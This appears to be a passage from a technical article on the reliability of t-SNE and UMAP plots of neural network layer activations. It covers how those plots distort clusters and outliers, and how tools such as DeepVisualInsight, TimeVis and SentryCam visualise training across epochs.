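UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) appeared in 2018. It first links each example to its k nearest neighbours, with k often set to 15. The link from i to j has weight exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add to log₂ k. If i's link to j has weight a and j's link to i has weight b, the combined weight is vᵢⱼ = a + b − ab.

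In the plot, the corresponding weight is wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + α‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖^(2β)), where α and β depend on how tightly the user allows dots to pack. UMAP's stated objective is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights, summed over all pairs:

Σ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ/wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ)/(1 − wᵢⱼ)) ]

The term multiplied by vᵢⱼ shrinks as linked dots move together, so it attracts them. The term multiplied by 1 − vᵢⱼ shrinks as unlinked dots move apart, so it repels them. Calculating the repulsion for every pair would be slow, so the program pulls two linked dots together and then pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen dots.

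This shortcut changes the balance of forces, so the program does not quite minimise the formula above. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), an analysis of what it does minimise, warns against taking any insight from a UMAP plot at face value and recommends confirming it with experiments. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster that compares the two methods, attributes most of the difference between them to how UMAP lays out the dots, and less to how each method models neighbours in the original space.

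### What Rauber and colleagues found with t-SNE

Rauber and colleagues' image experiments show what such plots can reveal about a classifier. They trained the plain network with four hidden layers and a convolutional network with 512 units in its last hidden layer, each separately on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (colour photographs of house-number digits). For each dataset, they recorded the activations for 2,000 randomly chosen test images and ran t-SNE on those activations with its default settings.

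They scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a dot's six nearest dots that belong to the same class as it, averaged over all dots. If ten equally common classes were scattered at random, the score would be about 10%.

| What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit | Network's test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| MNIST, plain network, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | – |
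| MNIST, same layer after 100 epochs | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN, plain network, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | – |
| SVHN, plain network, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN, plain network, last hidden layer, trained | 67% | 77.38% |
| SVHN, convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

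The untrained MNIST network's random weights kept much of the separation already present in the pixels, and training raised the score from 84% to 98%. Someone who saw only the trained network's plot might have credited training with all of the separation. On SVHN, where the untrained score was 21%, most of the separation in the trained network came from training.

A plot of a trained network therefore needs to be compared with a plot of the same examples in the same layer before training, made with the same settings. A plot of the raw inputs is also useful. Without these comparisons, a cluster may show only that its images resemble one another.

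Dots in the wrong cluster were often images that the network misclassified. One 3 in the MNIST plot lay beside the 5s, and the network had labelled it a 5. The convolutional SVHN network misclassified only two of the plotted training images, and one of those had the wrong label in the dataset. But two 7s lay near the 1s although the network classified them correctly, which Rauber and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting. They also cautioned that a different starting layout might not reproduce the same outliers.

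Their most convincing result came from SVHN, where almost every digit formed two clusters instead of one. They looked at the images and found that one cluster in each pair contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark ones. They reasoned that this difference was irrelevant to the task and that removing it should help, so they converted the images to greyscale edge maps, which are bright wherever the original changes sharply, and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the plain network and by 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared.

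Edge maps may also have helped for other reasons, since researchers already knew that different preprocessing sometimes improved results on SVHN. Still, the plot led to a prediction that the experiment could have refuted.

The opposite problem occurs with CIFAR-10, where the network classified 79% of the test images correctly, but only 53% of a dot's plotted neighbours shared its class. The output layer can rely on a few directions that distinguish the classes, even if those directions contribute little to the distance between two images. t-SNE computes that distance from all 512 units, weighted equally. Poor separation in the plot is therefore weak evidence that a network can't distinguish the classes, as Rauber and colleagues noted.

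### Why cluster sizes, gaps and positions mislead

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor measure of its spread in the layer, because σᵢ adapts to each example. Suppose that between two checkpoints a class contracts to a tenth of its width and stays far from the others. Each σᵢ also falls to a tenth of its value, and the probabilities within the class hardly change. t-SNE can then draw the class the same size as before, so a researcher checking whether classes tighten during training could miss the change. UMAP rescales distances around each example in a similar way. For questions about how tight classes are, Jeon and colleagues suggest densMAP, a variant of UMAP that tries to preserve density.

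The gaps between clusters are just as unreliable. The slow fall-off of the t-distribution stretches them. More fundamentally, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding a constant C to the squared distance between every pair of examples doesn't change the layouts t-SNE can settle on. The constant multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of its denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

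A t-SNE plot can reflect which points are nearest to each other without showing how much nearer they are. If points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 10 units apart across clusters, adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 100.005 and 100.50. The distance across clusters was ten times the distance within them and is now only half a per cent larger, but t-SNE draws the same picture. Bergam and colleagues did this to measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The altered dataset had far weaker clusters but gave an almost indistinguishable plot. Each cell's neighbours were in the same order, from nearest to furthest, in both datasets.

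A cluster's position in the plot depends heavily on the starting positions of the points. Once two clusters are well apart, Pᵢⱼ between their members is nearly zero, so moving one to the other side of the plot hardly affects the loss, and gradient descent does little to correct a poor arrangement. Kobak and Linderman (2021) showed how much the starting positions matter for both t-SNE and UMAP. Jeon and colleagues cite that work for its advice to start from the first principal components instead of random positions.

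The layout of a t-SNE plot depends on the random seed, so Hoyt and Owen used the same seed when they plotted successive layers. They still warned that the seed could strongly influence the location of an isolated cluster. This sensitivity also affects plots of training unless the researcher aligns the layouts over time. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found it hard to see a network learn the digit 1 in such plots.

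Settings can also make a plot show paths that do not exist in the data. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) varied the number of neighbours used to lay out cells, then used a standard technique to draw arrows showing how the cells develop. Depending on the setting, the arrows lost real continuity, pointed the wrong way or added new routes of development.

### How a plot can show clusters that are not there

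Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied false clusters by working out where one more example would land in a finished plot. They keep the existing dots fixed and place the new one where its loss is lowest. They can then move the new example gradually from one class to another in the original space and follow its dot.

As an example's features move gradually from one class to another, its dot in a t-SNE plot can stay with one cluster for much of the way and then jump to the other, whereas a faithful map would move it smoothly. This happens because t-SNE's loss for an example between two classes has two low points, one near each cluster, and is higher between them. If two classes overlap in the layer, the plot may therefore show a clean gap, with the ambiguous examples placed inside one cluster or the other. This makes the network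 look more certain about them than it is. Liu and colleagues also plotted ResNet-18 features for CIFAR-10 together with images from outside its ten classes. Some of the outside images landed inside the class clusters, with nothing to mark them as unfamiliar.

A low perplexity can also break a smooth cloud into small clumps. When only a few neighbours count, the loss has many local minima, and points that start near each other can settle in different ones. Raising the perplexity removes many of these breaks, but doesn't by itself fix the false gaps between overlapping classes.

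Bergam and colleagues go further and prove that any layout t-SNE can produce from any dataset also arises from a dataset in which all the distances are almost equal, and which therefore has practically no clusters. They started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes of this size gave strikingly different plots. They designed the changes to produce this effect, so the demonstration doesn't show how often false clusters occur in practice. However, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so the theorem isn't only about unusual datasets.

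Real clusters can also vanish from a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the data, the clusters disappeared. With a variance of 1 in each dimension, two points in the same cloud are typically about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre of its cloud, and not much further from the overall mean if the clouds are close together. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them towards it. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shapes of its clusters.

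t-SNE draws outliers closer to the other points than they really are. An example's neighbour probabilities sum to one however remote it is, so some of the other dots always pull on it. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, the gap between one dot and all the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (for plots at least one unit wide). In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

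Jeon and colleagues nevertheless say that t-SNE and UMAP are suited to finding outliers, based on a user study in which both did better than PCA. The disagreement is partly about what "outlier" means. Analysts often have to judge whether a dot belongs to a nearby cluster, and t-SNE may help with that, but it cannot show that an example is unlike anything else in the dataset. With a clothing classifier, for example, t-SNE may be a reasonable way to find a sneaker among the sandals but a bad way to find a photograph that isn't of clothing.

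### What the defenders can prove, and what anyone can check

Some theorems also support t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the early exaggeration phase recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, objected that this work showed only that each cluster shrinks, which would also happen if all the clusters collapsed onto one another. They proved that t-SNE also keeps the clusters apart for a broad class of well-separated data.

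These guarantees imply that strong clusters in a layer will appear in the plot, but not that clusters in the plot exist in the layer, which is what a reader of the plot has to infer. The guarantees also require demanding conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) on real datasets that have clear clusters but don't meet these conditions. t-SNE failed to show those clusters properly, even after reasonable tuning.

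A better defence is that t-SNE and UMAP are designed only to preserve local neighbourhoods, and do this well. Jeon and colleagues found support for this in benchmarks and in the user study, where people identified clusters most accurately with these two methods. t-SNE is also unaffected by adding a constant to every squared distance, which makes weak clusters look strong but also helps reveal weak clusters that are real. If every example carries its own random noise in thousands of dimensions, the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so it has little effect on the plot. When Bergam and colleagues increased the dimension of two bell-shaped clouds from 250 to 4,000, the distances became almost equal, but the plot still showed the two groups.

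This defence has a limit. Bergam and colleagues cite their own related proof that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbours in almost all datasets. Whether a particular plot has kept them has to be measured, and the neighbourhood hit doesn't measure it, because it only counts how many of the dots around an example share its class. Neighbourhood preservation is the share of an example's nearest neighbours in the layer that are still its nearest neighbours in the plot. A plot that shuffled the examples within each class but kept the classes apart could have a perfect neighbourhood hit and preserve hardly any neighbours.

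A measure called trustworthiness also takes into account how wrong each false neighbour is. For n examples and neighbourhoods of size k, *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic*, a paper on microbiome data, gives it as

1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

The inner sum covers the examples j that are among the k nearest to i in the plot but not in the original space, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank by distance from i in the original space. With k = 6, a false neighbour that ranks 7th in the original space adds 1 to the sum, and one that ranks 1,000th adds 994. Continuity swaps the roles of the two spaces, so it penalises true neighbours that the plot has moved away.

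Other checks assess individual dots. Liu and colleagues compute two scores for each dot. The first measures how far the dot would jump if its example changed moderately, which flags examples that may lie between classes. The second measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and they use it to choose a perplexity high enough to avoid false clumps. The distortions software package, described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, shows which neighbourhoods the layout has split up. Jeon and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then choosing a method and quality measure to suit it, tuning the settings by that measure, and checking for remaining distortions.

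In practice, few people seem to work this way. Eight of the 12 researchers Jeon and colleagues interviewed had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes. In the literature review, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. These are small samples, and the review judged each method's suitability without regard to its settings, which most papers didn't report. But choosing settings for clean separation is especially harmful in a study of class separation, because it selects for the result the plot is supposed to test.

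### Which readings survive

Standard t-SNE and UMAP don't use class labels, so they can produce a false cluster but can't use the labels to fill it with a single class. If nearly all of a dot's neighbours share its class, and the plot of the untrained network looks far more mixed, training has very probably brought examples of the same class together. But the plot can't show how wide the gap between two classes is, or whether it grew between epochs 20 and 40.

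Dots of the wrong colour inside a cluster are a better guide to confusion between two classes than the empty space between the clusters, because t-SNE can pull ambiguous examples into a cluster. Each of these dots is worth checking by finding the example's nearest neighbours using the layer's activations, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't depend on the layout.

When a class splits into two clusters, the split may be an artefact of the plot, so it needs to be tested by other means. Rauber and colleagues tested a split by changing the images. Hoyt and Owen saw two kinds of bag in linear projections, and the same two kinds formed distant clusters in their t-SNE plots up to layer 49. The linear projections don't depend on a random seed, so they are good evidence that the split is real.

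## How can plots from different epochs be compared, and decision regions added to them?

A researcher who runs t-SNE or UMAP separately at every epoch and plays the plots in order will see the dots move even after the network has stopped changing. The layout program causes some of the movement, and viewers can't distinguish it from movement caused by training. Researchers have tried several ways to remove the movement the program adds. One is to train a small network to do the projection, which also lets them colour the plot's background with the classifier's decision regions.

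### Movement that comes from the layout program

The losses of t-SNE and UMAP depend only on the distances between dots. Rotating, flipping or shifting the whole plot doesn't change those distances or the loss, so the program can produce the plot in any orientation. Two epochs with identical network activations can therefore give plots that differ by a rotation. Rotating a plot by an angle θ moves a dot at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2), so a quarter turn moves a dot 5 units from the centre by about 7 units.

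Two runs that start from different positions may also arrange the same ten clusters differently, and rotating one plot will then not reproduce the other.

To measure these effects, a researcher can lay out the same checkpoint twice with different random seeds. If the dots move as far between those two plots as they do between epochs 20 and 21, the movement between the epochs is not evidence that the network changed.

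### One projection or one layout for all epochs

A fixed linear projection makes plots from different epochs comparable because it applies the same weights at every checkpoint. For a hidden layer, the researcher has to choose which checkpoint supplies the projection weights. Principal components from the final checkpoint show the directions in which the examples end up spread out, but they can hide a separation that the network used early in training but not later. Computing the components from all the checkpoints together is a compromise, but it favours the epochs with the largest activations.

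A fixed projection can also show real movement that makes no difference to the classifier. If the penultimate layer's representations and the output layer's weights all rotate together, every dot in the plot moves, but the logits and the distances between representations stay the same.

The equivalent for a nonlinear method is a joint layout. The researcher puts the representations from all epochs into one table and runs t-SNE or UMAP once, so 2,000 examples at 100 checkpoints become 200,000 dots on shared axes. But if an example changes slowly, its nearest neighbours are its own copies from other epochs. With a perplexity of 30, the copies from the 15 epochs before and the 15 after can fill the whole neighbourhood. The plot then shows 2,000 separate threads and little about which examples resemble each other. M-PHATE, which Gigante and colleagues designed for plotting units, addresses this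 by linking points within an epoch separately from points across epochs.

### Rotating one layout onto another

The rotation is easy to correct after the layouts are finished. Li and Scheidegger (2021) do this in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let X and Y be two layouts of the same examples, with one row per example. The problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between matching dots, subject to QᵀQ = I, which allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. Centring both layouts first also removes any shift between them.

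This procedure matches examples rather than units, so it can align different epochs, layers or even networks. The earlier grand tour study by Li, Zhao and Scheidegger could align only consecutive layers, because it used the weights that connect them.

The program, UMAP Tour, lays the examples out in 15 dimensions instead of two and displays the result with a grand tour. Li and Scheidegger illustrate the reason with a Klein bottle, a closed surface that can't fit into three dimensions without passing through itself. UMAP tore the surface apart in three dimensions but kept it whole in four. Extra dimensions also reduced UMAP's loss on real activations from the image classifier GoogLeNet. The loss levelled off at eight dimensions for a layer of 40,768 units, but was still falling at 19 for the 1,000 softmax outputs. Li and Scheidegger chose 15 because it worked well in practice and kept the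 display fast.

Reducing the dimensions first also makes the alignment practical, since the computation needed for the decomposition grows with the cube of the number of columns. That cube is 3,375 for 15 columns and about 68 trillion for 40,768.

Li and Scheidegger checked whether the reduced layouts still represented the layers by using them to calculate how similar each pair of layers was. They compared the results with centred kernel alignment, an established similarity score, computed from the full activations. In four networks of different depths trained on CIFAR-10, the two scores had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the layouts preserve the overall similarity of layers, but weaker evidence about the single dots that viewers follow.

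Rotation can't correct for UMAP arranging the clusters in a different order, so these clusters will still move across the screen between epochs. The extra dimensions may make this less common, because ten clusters can all be equally far apart in nine or more dimensions, so their arrangement can differ in fewer ways between runs.

### Charging a price for movement

Another approach discourages the jumps while the program is computing the layouts. Rauber and colleagues included a new way of drawing the evolution of learned representations in their 2017 article. Three of them, Rauber, Falcão and Telea, had also introduced Dynamic t-SNE, a version of t-SNE for data that change over time. It lays out all the epochs together and minimises

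Σₜ KL(P(t)‖Q(t)) + λ Σₜ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ(t+1) − yᵢ(t)‖²

apart from a constant that λ can absorb. The first sum is the ordinary t-SNE loss at each epoch t. The second adds up the squared distance that each dot yᵢ travels from one epoch to the next. Setting λ to zero gives separate layouts, and a very large λ stops the dots from moving at all.

The penalty applies to real changes in the network as well as to arbitrary changes in the layout, and it favours slow movement over sudden movement. A dot that jumps 10 units in one epoch adds 100 to the second sum, while ten steps of one unit add only 10. In the MNIST network that suddenly learned the digit 1 at epoch 14, the penalty would tend to spread the jump over the epochs on either side. The 1s would start to move before the network had learned to recognise them, so a viewer would misjudge when it learned them.

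An alternative that takes less computation is to start each layout from the previous epoch's positions and adjust them by gradient descent. Later epochs then have no effect on earlier layouts, so they can't make the dots move early. However, an accidental arrangement in the first layout can persist throughout the animation.

### From dots to decision regions

t-SNE assigns a position to every example in the data it processes, but it provides no rule for placing a new example. A learned projection does. It is a small neural network φ that takes in a representation and outputs two coordinates, and a researcher can train it to minimise UMAP's loss. Once trained, it will place any representation from the same layer, including those of new examples.

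A second network, ψ, can learn the reverse step, from two coordinates back to a full representation. Together the two form an autoencoder, with φ as the encoder and ψ as the decoder. The decoder is what makes it possible to draw decision regions, since most places on the screen have no example whose class could supply the colour. The program colours each pixel as follows:

1. Take the pixel's coordinates y and compute ψ(y), a vector with one number for each unit in the layer.
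2. Feed this vector into the rest of the classifier to get the logits.
3. Give the pixel the colour of the class with the highest logit, or leave it white if the top two are nearly equal.

An earlier tool, DeepView, also drew decision regions. According to *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), DeepView applies UMAP to distances that combine how far apart two inputs are with how differently the classifier treats them. It decodes a pixel using the original vectors of nearby dots. The available program could not handle much more than 1,000 examples. Fitting it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 1,305 seconds, compared with 20 for the paper's own tool, also called DeepVisualInsight.

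### DeepVisualInsight and its four requirements

DeepVisualInsight trains a new autoencoder for every epoch of the classifier's training. Yang and colleagues require each autoencoder to preserve four things. In the formulas, xᵢ is the representation of example i, yᵢ is its dot in the plot, N is the number of examples, and Nₖ is a set of k nearest neighbours.

- **Neighbours.** Examples that are close in the layer should be close on the screen. The measure is neighbourhood preservation, (1/N) Σᵢ |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)|/k.
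- **Distance to the boundary.** The formula is the same, but the neighbours are now the k nearest points on the boundary between two classes. A point counts as on the boundary if its two highest logits differ by at most 0.1 after the program has rescaled all its logits to run from 0 to 1. Logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 become 1, 0.95 and 0, so that point qualifies. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and that point does not.
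- **Decoding.** A representation should survive the trip to the screen and back. The error is (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ψ(φ(xᵢ))‖².
- **Continuity.** A dot should move little if its example has kept its neighbours. Let sᵢ be the share of its k nearest neighbours that example i keeps from one epoch to the next, and mᵢ the distance its dot moves. The correlation between sᵢ and mᵢ should be as negative as possible.

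Real datasets contain few images on a decision boundary, so the program makes some. It blends two images that the classifier assigns to different classes, then adjusts the proportions by repeated halving until the classifier scores the two classes almost equally. One of the images contributes at least 60% of the blend, which keeps the result fairly realistic. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the program makes 5,000 such blends.

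The autoencoder's loss combines UMAP's loss with the decoding error. Errors count more in activations that strongly affect the two highest logits, because those logits determine the colour and the position of the boundary. To keep the plots consistent across epochs, each autoencoder starts from the previous epoch's weights, and a penalty discourages the weights from changing. The penalty is stronger when the examples have kept more of their neighbours on average.

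Yang and colleagues tested DeepVisualInsight on ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 512 units in its penultimate layer. They trained one network on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the training images, t-SNE preserved far more neighbours than any other method, including DeepVisualInsight. UMAP preserved about as many neighbours as DeepVisualInsight, and its decoded representations kept their predicted class about as often. DeepVisualInsight was clearly better at preserving boundary neighbours. It also decoded points thousands of times faster than UMAP, although the paper's text and table give different figures.

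The results for continuity are less impressive. On CIFAR-10 training images, the correlation between how many neighbours an example kept and how far its dot moved was −0.463, compared with −0.453 for a version of UMAP that also carried over what it had learned from the previous epoch. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were −0.626 and −0.622. A correlation of −0.46 means that, in a straight-line fit, the number of neighbours kept accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how far dots moved. Some of the rest may reflect real changes that a count of neighbours misses. But seeing a dot move is only weak evidence that its example has changed neighbours.

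### A cat among altered dogs

The paper's opening example concerns adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial images, meaning images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Over three rounds on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial images rose from 51.3% to 67.8% and then 68.8%. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 90.3% and then 89.9%.

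The plot follows a test photograph of a cat and its ten nearest adversarial images, all labelled "dog". As training continues, the ten adversarial dots move into the dog region, as they should. The cat photograph's dot moves with them, and the network ends up misclassifying it.

The accuracy figures already showed a trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy. The plot suggests that one cat image became misclassified because it lay close to altered dog images, and training moved the decision boundary past all of them together. But this is only one image, and a fall of 2.4 percentage points corresponds to about 240 of the 10,000 test images. Checking the explanation would require testing whether the newly misclassified images had more adversarial neighbours from the wrong class than other test images did. This needs only the 512 activations, not the plot.

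### False movement and TimeVis

In a second 2022 paper, *Temporality Spatialization*, the same group (Yang, Lin and colleagues) found faults in DeepVisualInsight. They examined its plots for the last four of 100 epochs of training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. By then the loss and accuracy had stopped changing, and almost all the training images were keeping their nearest neighbours. But one dot moved back and forth across the plot even though its representation and neighbours stayed the same. Between epochs 99 and 100, a new green region for the class "bird" appeared near the cat region, although the birds in it were no closer to cats in the layer than before.

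Yang and colleagues attribute these errors to retraining the autoencoder at every epoch, which introduces randomness. They also report the opposite error, in which a dot stays still while its representation changes a lot. They attribute this to the continuity penalty, which can hold back the few changing examples when most are stable.

Their replacement, TimeVis, trains one autoencoder for all epochs. It collects the representations from every epoch and joins them in a graph with two kinds of link:

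- Links in space join an example to its nearest neighbours at the same epoch.
- Links in time join an example to the most similar versions of itself at other epochs.

The program then trains the autoencoder to reproduce this graph on the screen. The layout is joint, but counting the two kinds of neighbour separately keeps an example's own copies from crowding out the other examples. The encoder and decoder are the same at every epoch, so a dot moves only if its representation changes. Each pixel also decodes to the same vector at every epoch, so its colour changes only if the later part of the classifier changes.

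This stability has a drawback at early epochs. A pixel may decode to a vector typical of late training, when the classes are far apart. Its colour at epoch 2 then shows how the classifier at that epoch would label a vector unlike any the network was producing.

The full graph would cover 8 million representations (50,000 images over 160 epochs), so TimeVis keeps only a sample from each epoch. It starts with some random examples, draws a ball of fixed radius around each, and adds more examples until the balls cover a chosen share of the data. The times below are totals for all epochs, and the average speed-up is close to the 15-fold speed-up that Yang and colleagues claim.

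| Images | Epochs | DeepVisualInsight | TimeVis | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 13.9 hours | 67 minutes | 12 times |
| MNIST | 20 | 2.7 hours | 9 minutes | 17 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 6.4 hours | 23 minutes | 17 times |

To test whether the dots' paths were faithful, Yang and colleagues took each example at one epoch and ranked its versions at other epochs by distance, first in the layer and then in the plot. The two rankings agreed more closely in TimeVis than in DeepVisualInsight, especially late in training. DeepVisualInsight was better at preserving distances to the boundary, and the two tools were about equal at preserving neighbours and at decoding.

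On the original continuity measure, TimeVis did slightly better than DeepVisualInsight on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but worse on Fashion-MNIST, where it scored −0.16 and DeepVisualInsight scored −0.32. The TimeVis paper also reports −0.24 for DeepVisualInsight on CIFAR-10 training images, whereas the earlier paper reported −0.46 for the same kind of network. The measure evidently depends on details of the set-up, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

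### Plots that update during training

TimeVis can start only when training has finished, which is too late to stop a run that is going wrong. In *Neural Surveillance*, Yang and Dong (2024) introduced SentryCam to draw each checkpoint soon after it appears. They also wanted it to accept new data and to avoid the separate tuning that TimeVis needs for each dataset. The details here come from the paper's first version, from May 2024.

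Like TimeVis, SentryCam uses links in space and time, but it compares the current epoch with only a few earlier ones, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, ... epochs back. At epoch 100, it uses epochs 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, which cover both recent and distant history. The number of comparisons grows logarithmically with the number of epochs.

The weight of a link in time is the cosine of the angle between two representations. It depends on their directions and not their lengths, so doubling every activation in one of them doesn't change the weight. Yang and Dong give the range of this value as 0 to 1, which is correct if no activation is negative, as after the function max(0, z), but in general the cosine can be as low as −1.

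To save time, the program discards part of the data. It measures how densely the examples fill the space and searches for the largest share it can remove without the density falling below a set threshold. Yang and Dong found that the quality of the plots declined slowly at first as they removed more data, then sharply.

The average delay between a checkpoint and its plot was compared for two kinds of classifier, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Food-101 is a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. All times are in seconds.

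| Classifier and images | One epoch of training | SentryCam delay | TimeVis delay | DeepVisualInsight delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 11 | 66 | 5,083 | 12,374 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 28 | 67 | 8,269 | 14,863 |
| ResNet, Food-101 | 238 | 235 | 8,889 | 5,171 |
| Vision transformer, Food-101 | 683 | 484 | 8,855 | 14,341 |

On Food-101, the average plot was ready before the next checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the plot arrived about six epochs late, which hardly matters in a run of 200. But a single process that took 66 seconds per plot would fall another 55 seconds behind every epoch. The delay can stay constant only if several processes run in parallel or the tool skips some checkpoints.

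SentryCam generally equalled or beat two older tools, TimeVis and DeepVisualInsight, at preserving neighbours and at decoding. Its paths over time were about as faithful as those of TimeVis, which has more information because it uses every epoch. TimeVis failed to decode the ResNet's representations of Food-101, and DeepVisualInsight failed with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

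A plot can score well on a measure of movement and still be useless for studying class separation. For the ResNet on Food-101, DeepVisualInsight scored higher than SentryCam on the faithfulness of its paths, but its plot had collapsed into one long streak that showed almost nothing about the classes.

Other tools also run during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented one at the IEEE VIS conference in *An In-Situ Visual Analytics Framework for Deep Neural Networks*. Another, documented in galilai-group's *Source code for stable_pretraining.callbacks.latent_viz*, trains a two-dimensional projection network alongside the main model and by default updates it every ten batches. The user can delay its start until the main model has settled. Training the two together is convenient, but it brings back the original difficulty, because the projection changes at the same time as the representations.

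### What the coloured regions leave out

The decoder maps the flat plot onto a two-dimensional sheet, usually curved, inside the layer's space. The colours show the classifier's predictions only on that sheet, which misses much of the space in a 512-dimensional layer. Most examples lie somewhat off the sheet. The colour under a dot therefore shows the class predicted for ψ(φ(x)), the nearby vector that the decoder produces, and this may differ from the class predicted for x itself. For example, a cat that the network classifies correctly can appear in the dog region.

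A simple precaution is to mark each dot with the network's actual prediction. Rauber and colleagues did this in their t-SNE plots, which show misclassified examples as triangles in the colour of the class the network wrongly predicted.

The shapes of the regions can also mislead. In a ResNet18, the logits are weighted sums of the 512 activations, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. The region where a class has the highest logit is convex, meaning a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it, so a class can't have two separate regions in this layer. If a plot shows two green patches for birds, the sheet has passed through the single bird region twice. The curved borders in these plots also come from the shape of the sheet.

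A flat plot doesn't have room for every possible border between classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and in a 512-dimensional layer every pair can share a border. On a plane where each class has a single patch, at most 24 pairs can, because a flat map of n regions has at most 3n − 6 pairs of neighbours. If all 45 pairs share borders in the layer, at least 21 of those borders will be missing from the plot. The cat and ship regions may therefore touch in the layer even if they don't touch on the plot.

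Distances to the border also need to be interpreted with care. DeepVisualInsight locates the boundary by blending pairs of images, which is quick and produces fairly natural-looking images. An adversarial alteration may take an image across the boundary by a much shorter route that no blend follows, so a dot deep inside its region may represent an image that the network would misclassify after a tiny alteration.

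### Do these tools help people find faults?

The papers that introduced DeepVisualInsight, TimeVis and SentryCam contain measurements and case studies, but no user studies. The measurements show how accurately a plot reproduces certain features of the layer, but not whether someone looking at it will find a fault sooner. Xianglin Yang and Jin Song Dong co-wrote all three papers, and their group proposed the four requirements, built the tools to meet them and ran the comparisons. To its credit, the group also published the errors in its own first tool.

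The case studies mostly show what the researchers already knew. In one, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label. In DeepVisualInsight's plots, correctly labelled images moved into the region of their class within a few epochs. Mislabelled images took longer to move into the region of their wrong label, and some entered it only late in training. In another case, they plotted the images that different methods chose for further training. Images chosen by a method designed to pick varied ones were spread across the plot, while those chosen by a method designed to pick uncertain ones were near the boundaries.

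The mislabelled images had black centres in the plot, so the viewer knew where to look. Someone debugging a real dataset wouldn't have those marks, and would have to notice a few slow dots among 50,000. Yang and Dong cite two numerical methods for the same task. One counts how often the network stops classifying an example correctly after having learned it. The other records the average and spread, over the epochs, of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. Either produces a list that a person can sort. It would be useful to give some participants the animation and others the sorted list, then count how many wrong labels each group found in an hour.

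SentryCam's case study shows how easily a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a plot. Yang and Dong trained a small network to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, giving it the digits in five groups, one after another. Networks trained this way tend to forget earlier groups, so the researchers tried two methods meant to prevent it. They plotted the earlier groups after the network had learned the later ones, and concluded from the plots that forgetting had affected the first group most.

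The paper's accuracy table doesn't match the plot. With experience replay, accuracy was 94.3% on the first group and 82.8% on the third, so the third was worse affected. With the other method, accuracy was almost the same on both groups, at 60.8% and 60.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The first group's clusters may still have lost their shape in the layer without much effect on accuracy, because the output layer needs only a few directions that distinguish odd from even. But the five accuracy figures were a better guide than the plot to what the network had forgotten.

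## What do plots show when each point is a neuron or a whole network?

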